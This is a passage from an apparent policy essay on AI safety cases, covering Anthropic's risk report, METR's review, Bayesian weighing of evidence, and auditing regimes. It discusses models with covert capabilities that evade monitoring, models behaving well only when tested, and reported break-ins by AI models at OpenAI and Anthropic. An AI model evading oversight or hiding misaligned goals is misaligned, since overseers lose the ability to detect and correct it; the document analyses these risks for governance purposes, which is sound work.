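When evidence is this indirect, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. A safety case puts it on the developer, who must give a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to explain to the regulator how their installation could fail and why their precautions are adequate.

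Anthropic once made a similar promise in its scaling policy. For models past a future threshold, it would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a trial attempt at this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level set beforehand. The difference matters to a regulator because a risk report that honestly finds a high risk has still done its job, while a safety case that finds one has failed.

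A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorts the arguments for AI into several forms, of which three matter most here.

The developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm even if nobody stops it. This is the simplest argument to test, although testers have to get the model to perform as well as it can.

A developer can also argue that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to cause harm. To check this, testers play the attacker, or have a model do so, and measure how often monitoring catches the attempt. Suppose monitoring catches 30% of attempts and a model needs ten attempts to do serious damage. If the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance of catching at least one. If all ten exploit the same gap in the monitoring, the chance may be no better than 30%. Somebody also has to understand the warning and act on it in time, which OpenAI's staff did not do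 before the Hugging Face break-in.

The third argument is that the model could cause the harm and get past the safeguards but can be trusted not to. This argument is the hardest to support, because a trustworthy model and one that behaves well only when tested can produce the same results.

The same forms of argument apply to the risk of a pandemic. A developer can argue that its model knows too little to help an attacker, that classifiers would block the help, or that the model would reliably refuse. The argument about classifiers can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

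### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three forms of argument. It covers models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The core of the argument is a product:

**risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

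Anthropic argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from milder or rarer kinds. Both arguments depend heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act against their overseers without leaving signs that the company would catch. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

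Even a small chance that a model has strong covert capabilities can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 10% chance that a misaligned model attempts something catastrophic, and a 10% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case all three figures are 50%. The overall risk rises to about 0.7%, and most of it comes from the 5% case. More evidence that safeguards work against models *without* such capabilities would barely change the result.

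Mowshowitz agrees that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but he finds other parts of the argument less convincing. He argues that if widespread misalignment existed, it would have escaped detection, so there would be little reason to expect safeguards to have contained it. He also objects that Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do serious damage and then treats addressing those eight as nearly enough. The company had already thought of them, so they are a poor sample of what could surprise it. The list focuses on deliberate sabotage, while much of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing other aims.

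On October 20, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

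The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The result is still informative because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, relying mostly on one of the three kinds of support Anthropic had offered.

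### Why the support expires

The inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, becomes false once a model is capable enough. Suppose current models have a quarter of the ability that a catastrophe would require, and ability doubles every 4.7 months, the rate AISI measured for the length of hacking tasks. Models would then reach the required ability in a little over nine months. The 14 weeks between July 15 and METR's review would be about a third of that time.

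Progress can also be sudden. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed the AISI range that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A safety case based on Sol's failures would not have applied to Astra.

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that its analysis of Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The company had already released both when it published the report in late October 2025. It also stated the conditions under which the report would apply to a later model, which is useful because readers can tell when the argument no longer applies.

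It is also getting harder to show that models lack an ability. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Models had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By November, METR found the risk from the July models low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

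Outsiders may not see the best evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Experience from use is a weak substitute for the inability argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Nobody had yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model. The break-in happened in testing, so the record of public use was still accurate, but METR lacked relevant evidence.

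### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

Developers could object that a safety case is impossible to make, because no number of tests can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. A regulator who demanded such proof would be applying the strong form of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein criticises, and would ban every model.

Other industries do not require proof of zero risk. Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for about 1,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate. Manufacturers instead test the parts, calculate how their failures could combine, and look for single causes that could disable several parts at once.

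This reply only partly works for AI. Aircraft engineers know what most parts do and how often they break, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a model's internal workings. A covert capability could also cause several safeguards to fail together.

It is better to ask developers for narrower claims, because no test can rule out dangerous aims in every situation. A developer can instead assume that a model has such aims, give it access to only certain systems, and measure whether monitoring catches attempts to misuse that access. The result applies only to that model and those systems, but other people can check it. Developers can also fit the claim to the decision, since they need to show much less to run a model in a closed laboratory than to give it control of a company's computers.

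Some risks will remain impossible to rule out, and in those cases the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Developers can get most of the evidence more easily than others can, which is a reason to place at least the initial burden of proof on them.

Safety cases can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has already chosen a release date has a similar incentive to look for reasons to proceed.

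Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for formal verification. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Someone would still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but it would be easier to notice when a safety case depends on an assumption that no longer holds.

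## Weighing evidence of different kinds

The evidence on whether a model is safe enough to release is rarely consistent. In biology, for example, a model may score far above experts on written tests but make no significant difference to how beginners perform in a trial. Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability, provides a way to use both results instead of only the more convincing one.

### Combining a test with a trial

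Take the claim that a model gives beginners real help in making a pathogen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision-maker thinks this 5% likely before seeing either result. This starting figure is the prior. For each result, the decision-maker then estimates how much likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the likelihood ratio. The rule is

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

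Suppose a decision-maker initially gives a danger a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. If a high test score is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, seeing one raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If a trial then gives a result that is half as likely when the danger is real, the odds fall to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%, which is still almost twice the initial estimate.

That probability may still be too low to justify a precaution. The worked example of the break-even rule used a 5% chance that someone makes a determined attempt with the model's help and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. With those figures, a $50 million measure that halves the risk of a $100 billion loss is worth its cost only if the probability that the model gives real help is above 20%.

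The likelihood ratio of a null result depends on the trial's statistical power. A trial with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect and a 95% chance of finding nothing if there is no effect, so a null result has a ratio of about 0.21. That would cut a 17% probability of a real effect to about 4%. A null result from a trial with 21% power has a ratio of 0.83 and would cut the probability only to 15%.

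The size of the measured effect is more informative than whether it was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the confidence interval in Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that its result was about a third as likely if AI doubled beginners' success as if AI made no difference. This likelihood ratio should be closer to 1 for claims about newer models, because the trial used models from mid-2025, and close to 1 for claims about skilled attackers, because the trial tested only beginners.

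A high test score becomes weaker evidence of danger as more harmless models achieve one. If 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones get a high score, a dangerous model is four times as likely to get one as a harmless model. Once those figures rise to 96% and 80%, it is only 1.2 times as likely, and another high score should hardly change anyone's mind.

The prior remains a matter of judgement. With the same two results, someone who started at 1% would end at 2%, and someone who started at 30% would end at 46%. Many forensic scientists therefore report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. AI evaluators could do the same, so that readers who disagree about the prior could still agree on how much weight to give a new result.

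### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose there are two high test scores, each with a ratio of four, and no trial. Multiplying both ratios gives odds of 16 to 19, or 46%. This is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, knowing the first score would not help us predict the second. If the second test merely rewords the questions in the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. The break-even point of 20% lies between these figures, so counting the same evidence twice would lead the decision-maker to adopt a measure that is not worthwhile.

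Most real cases fall in between. If, given the first score, the second is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the probability that the danger is real is 30%. Two written virology tests probably overlap a lot, while a written test and a laboratory trial overlap much less.

Overlap between pieces of evidence is harder to notice when they take different forms. A forecaster may raise an estimate of pandemic risk after reading about a model's virology score, and an expert may then mention both the score and the estimate in a warning to a regulator. The regulator has three documents but perhaps only one piece of evidence, the score. Asking the forecaster and the expert what they based their judgements on would reveal this.

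### Grading the evidence

Many fields with mixed evidence use categories instead of probabilities. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to review studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence on how a substance might cause cancer. They rate each kind of evidence separately and then combine the ratings.

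| IARC class | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Supporting evidence of at least two kinds, one of them involving people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Supporting evidence of one kind |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence of any kind |

These rules limit double counting. Animal studies alone normally cannot move a substance beyond class 2B, however many of them agree. An AI version could treat incidents, human trials and capability tests as separate kinds of evidence. The model in the example would be rated "possibly" dangerous based on its test scores, and ten more written tests would not change that rating.

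IARC grades the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer (a hazard), not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in class 1, but smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. In July 2023, IARC put the sweetener aspartame in class 2B, and on the same day a separate expert committee that estimates risk left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than nine cans of diet soda a day to exceed it.

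A regulator who confused the strength of the evidence with the severity of the danger would treat a well-documented minor danger as more urgent than a poorly documented catastrophic one. This mistake is easy to make with many capability thresholds, because crossing one is evidence of a hazard but does not show how many people could exploit it.

Medical reviewers use a scheme called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence about a treatment is. Randomised trials start at "high", and reviewers mark them down for problems such as small samples or participants who differ from the patients in question. Under GRADE, Active Site's trial might drop two levels to "low" as evidence about current models, one for its wide confidence interval and one for its older models and substitute tasks. Reviewers rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Doctors can strongly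 recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient may otherwise die. Precautions against dangers that developers cannot rule out are based on the same reasoning.

### Oxford's risk tiers

In *Risk Tiers*, a proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Caputo and colleagues suggest sorting models by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with responses that developers or regulators choose in advance. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For a relatively insignificant harm, the figures are 85% and 95%.

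Cyberattacks are a good candidate for numerical estimates because companies already report many of them and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For risks that assessors can only describe in scenarios, they would put a model in the top tier if a scenario came fully true and in a lower tier if it came partly true. They would rely on capabilities alone only where neither numerical estimates nor scenarios work.

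Each tier would have a safety buffer, larger in the higher tiers and where measurement is poor. Suppose the tier for stronger safeguards starts at a 20% chance that the model gives real help, and assessors estimate the chance at 9.5% but think the true figure could be three times as high. A buffer that allowed for this error would put the model in the stricter tier. It would also cause more false alarms, which are easier to justify when they trigger a safeguard than when they trigger a long halt.

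Assessors would repeat the classification from before training until after release, so a new jailbreak could move an old model into a higher tier even though the model had not changed.

The proposal's main weakness is that the fallback methods put different risks on different scales. A "dangerous" rating based on expected damage from cyberattacks may not mean the same as one based on a scenario about loss of control. A single tier also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A model might be rated "dangerous" because assessors have good evidence of a moderate risk or weak evidence of an enormous one, and more testing would be likely to change the rating much only in the second case. Publishing an IARC-style grade for strength of evidence beside the tier would fix this second problem. The cut-offs would also need regular revision, since Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technological change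 has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

### Who should do the weighing

People can follow the same scheme and still reach different answers, so it matters who applies it.

| Who weighs | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lowest | High | Complete | Fast |
| Paid auditors | Depends on the contract | Varies | What the contract allows | Depends on the scope |
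| Licensed verifiers | Better, though developers choose them | Government sets a minimum | Company operations and records | A report every six months |
| Government testers | High from industry, lower from politics | Strong on security, but short of staff | Mostly voluntary in the US | Limited by the time before release |
| Courts | Highest | Depends on expert witnesses | Can compel documents | Usually slow |

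Developers know their models best and can test them at every stage. But Caputo and colleagues warn that the pressure to cut corners will be strongest around the most advanced models, which also pose the most risk. Even without falsifying results, a developer can mislead others by choosing which ones to publish.

Suppose a harmless model passes a safety test 90% of the time, a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, and the prior probability of danger is 20%. One pass on a test chosen beforehand lowers the probability of danger to about 5%. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes only one that the model passed, the probability should fall only to about 14%, because a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. Outsiders therefore need to know about every test the developer ran.

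Paid auditors are the main check in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, adopt internal controls, pay for outside assessments, and have an independent board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

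The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must set minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will have hired them up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

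The accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

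Licensed verifiers would fill part of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum qualifications and independence rules for verifiers, and could revoke their licences. King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that only "very large" developers would need a verifier to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. These companies have both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. For "large" developers, an auditor would certify only that the company follows its own framework, so a weak framework could pass.

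King would change "and" to "or", because a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it sold anything. Under the bill, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. King would also let them lower it, or add benchmark scores as a second way for a model to qualify.

Each developer would choose its own verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no company wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That gives verifiers a reason to be quick and cheap, but not to be strict. Only the threat of losing their licence would give them a reason to be strict. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, says the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice. For catastrophic risks, it could take a very long time for inadequate work to be exposed. If a lax verifier let the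 yearly risk of catastrophe rise to 0.3%, the chance that a catastrophe would expose the failure within ten years would be only about 3%.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and their factories polluted less. Judging a safety framework is much harder than measuring pollution, but Congress could copy the random assignment and the rechecks.

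Fathom also wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early, because otherwise it might be able to intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. Without such tools, a verifier could report every six months that a company's safeguards were inadequate, with little effect. At the rate AISI measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would also grow about 2.4-fold in the six months between reports. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors' methods are developing more slowly than the systems they evaluate.

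Government testers do not depend on developers for income, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers. In the US, developers can already submit models for testing up to 30 days before release under a voluntary framework (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

On December 8, Microsoft called for Congress to make government testing mandatory. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) would require this testing before the release of models that define the frontier, in addition to the developer's own tests and independent assessments. Its president, Brad Smith, said voluntary disclosure was not enough (AsiaOne, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes him as saying the industry "has created a system that no one within it controls". Microsoft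 did not sign the September accord, and its proposal would bind its competitors as well as itself.

Mandatory testing would help most with access, because a developer could no longer refuse or withdraw when relations with the government were bad. It would not solve the staff shortage. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Political independence is another problem, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Publishing the test methods after a delay would let outsiders check whether officials had treated companies alike.

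Courts are the most independent, but they usually see the evidence after the harm. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in, which Duball describes, may force OpenAI to hand over documents that no auditor has seen. Judges also disagree about how to combine evidence. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a judge who had gone through the studies behind an expert's opinion and found that they did not support it. In *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), an appeals court accepted testimony from an expert who had combined several lines of evidence to conclude that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia. Considering each study only in isolation can be a serious mistake. If four independent results are each twice as likely when a danger is real as when it is not, together they raise a 5% probability of danger to 46%, while any one of them would raise it only to 9.5%.

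No single group does well on all four criteria, so it makes sense to divide the work. Developers can supply the full record, verifiers they did not choose can grade it, and government testers can check the claims that matter most. Courts are better suited to reviewing drastic orders than to making the first judgement about a model.

### When sharing evidence leads to penalties

All these groups depend on developers for information, and developers still provide much of it voluntarily. As with incident reports, developers will probably share less if the information can lead to a fine or a blocked release, and outside evaluators could lose access too. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with the company's agreement, which Anthropic might be less willing to give if an unfavourable review automatically stopped a release.

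Microsoft proposes requiring companies to report defined critical incidents, with a separate, protected channel for near misses and warning signs. If the law requires a report and penalizes companies for hiding incidents, the absence of a report is some evidence that no critical incident happened, whereas under a voluntary system it is hardly any evidence.

A company that reports a danger can't be fully protected from the consequences, because no government could promise to ignore a warning of an imminent attack. A government could promise not to fine the company for what it reports, but having a model suspended may cost the company far more than a fine. Mandatory testing would let officials look for the danger themselves, so they would depend less on the company's goodwill. They would still need the company's records to learn how a model had behaved during training, which is where the first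 signs of the Hugging Face break-in appeared.
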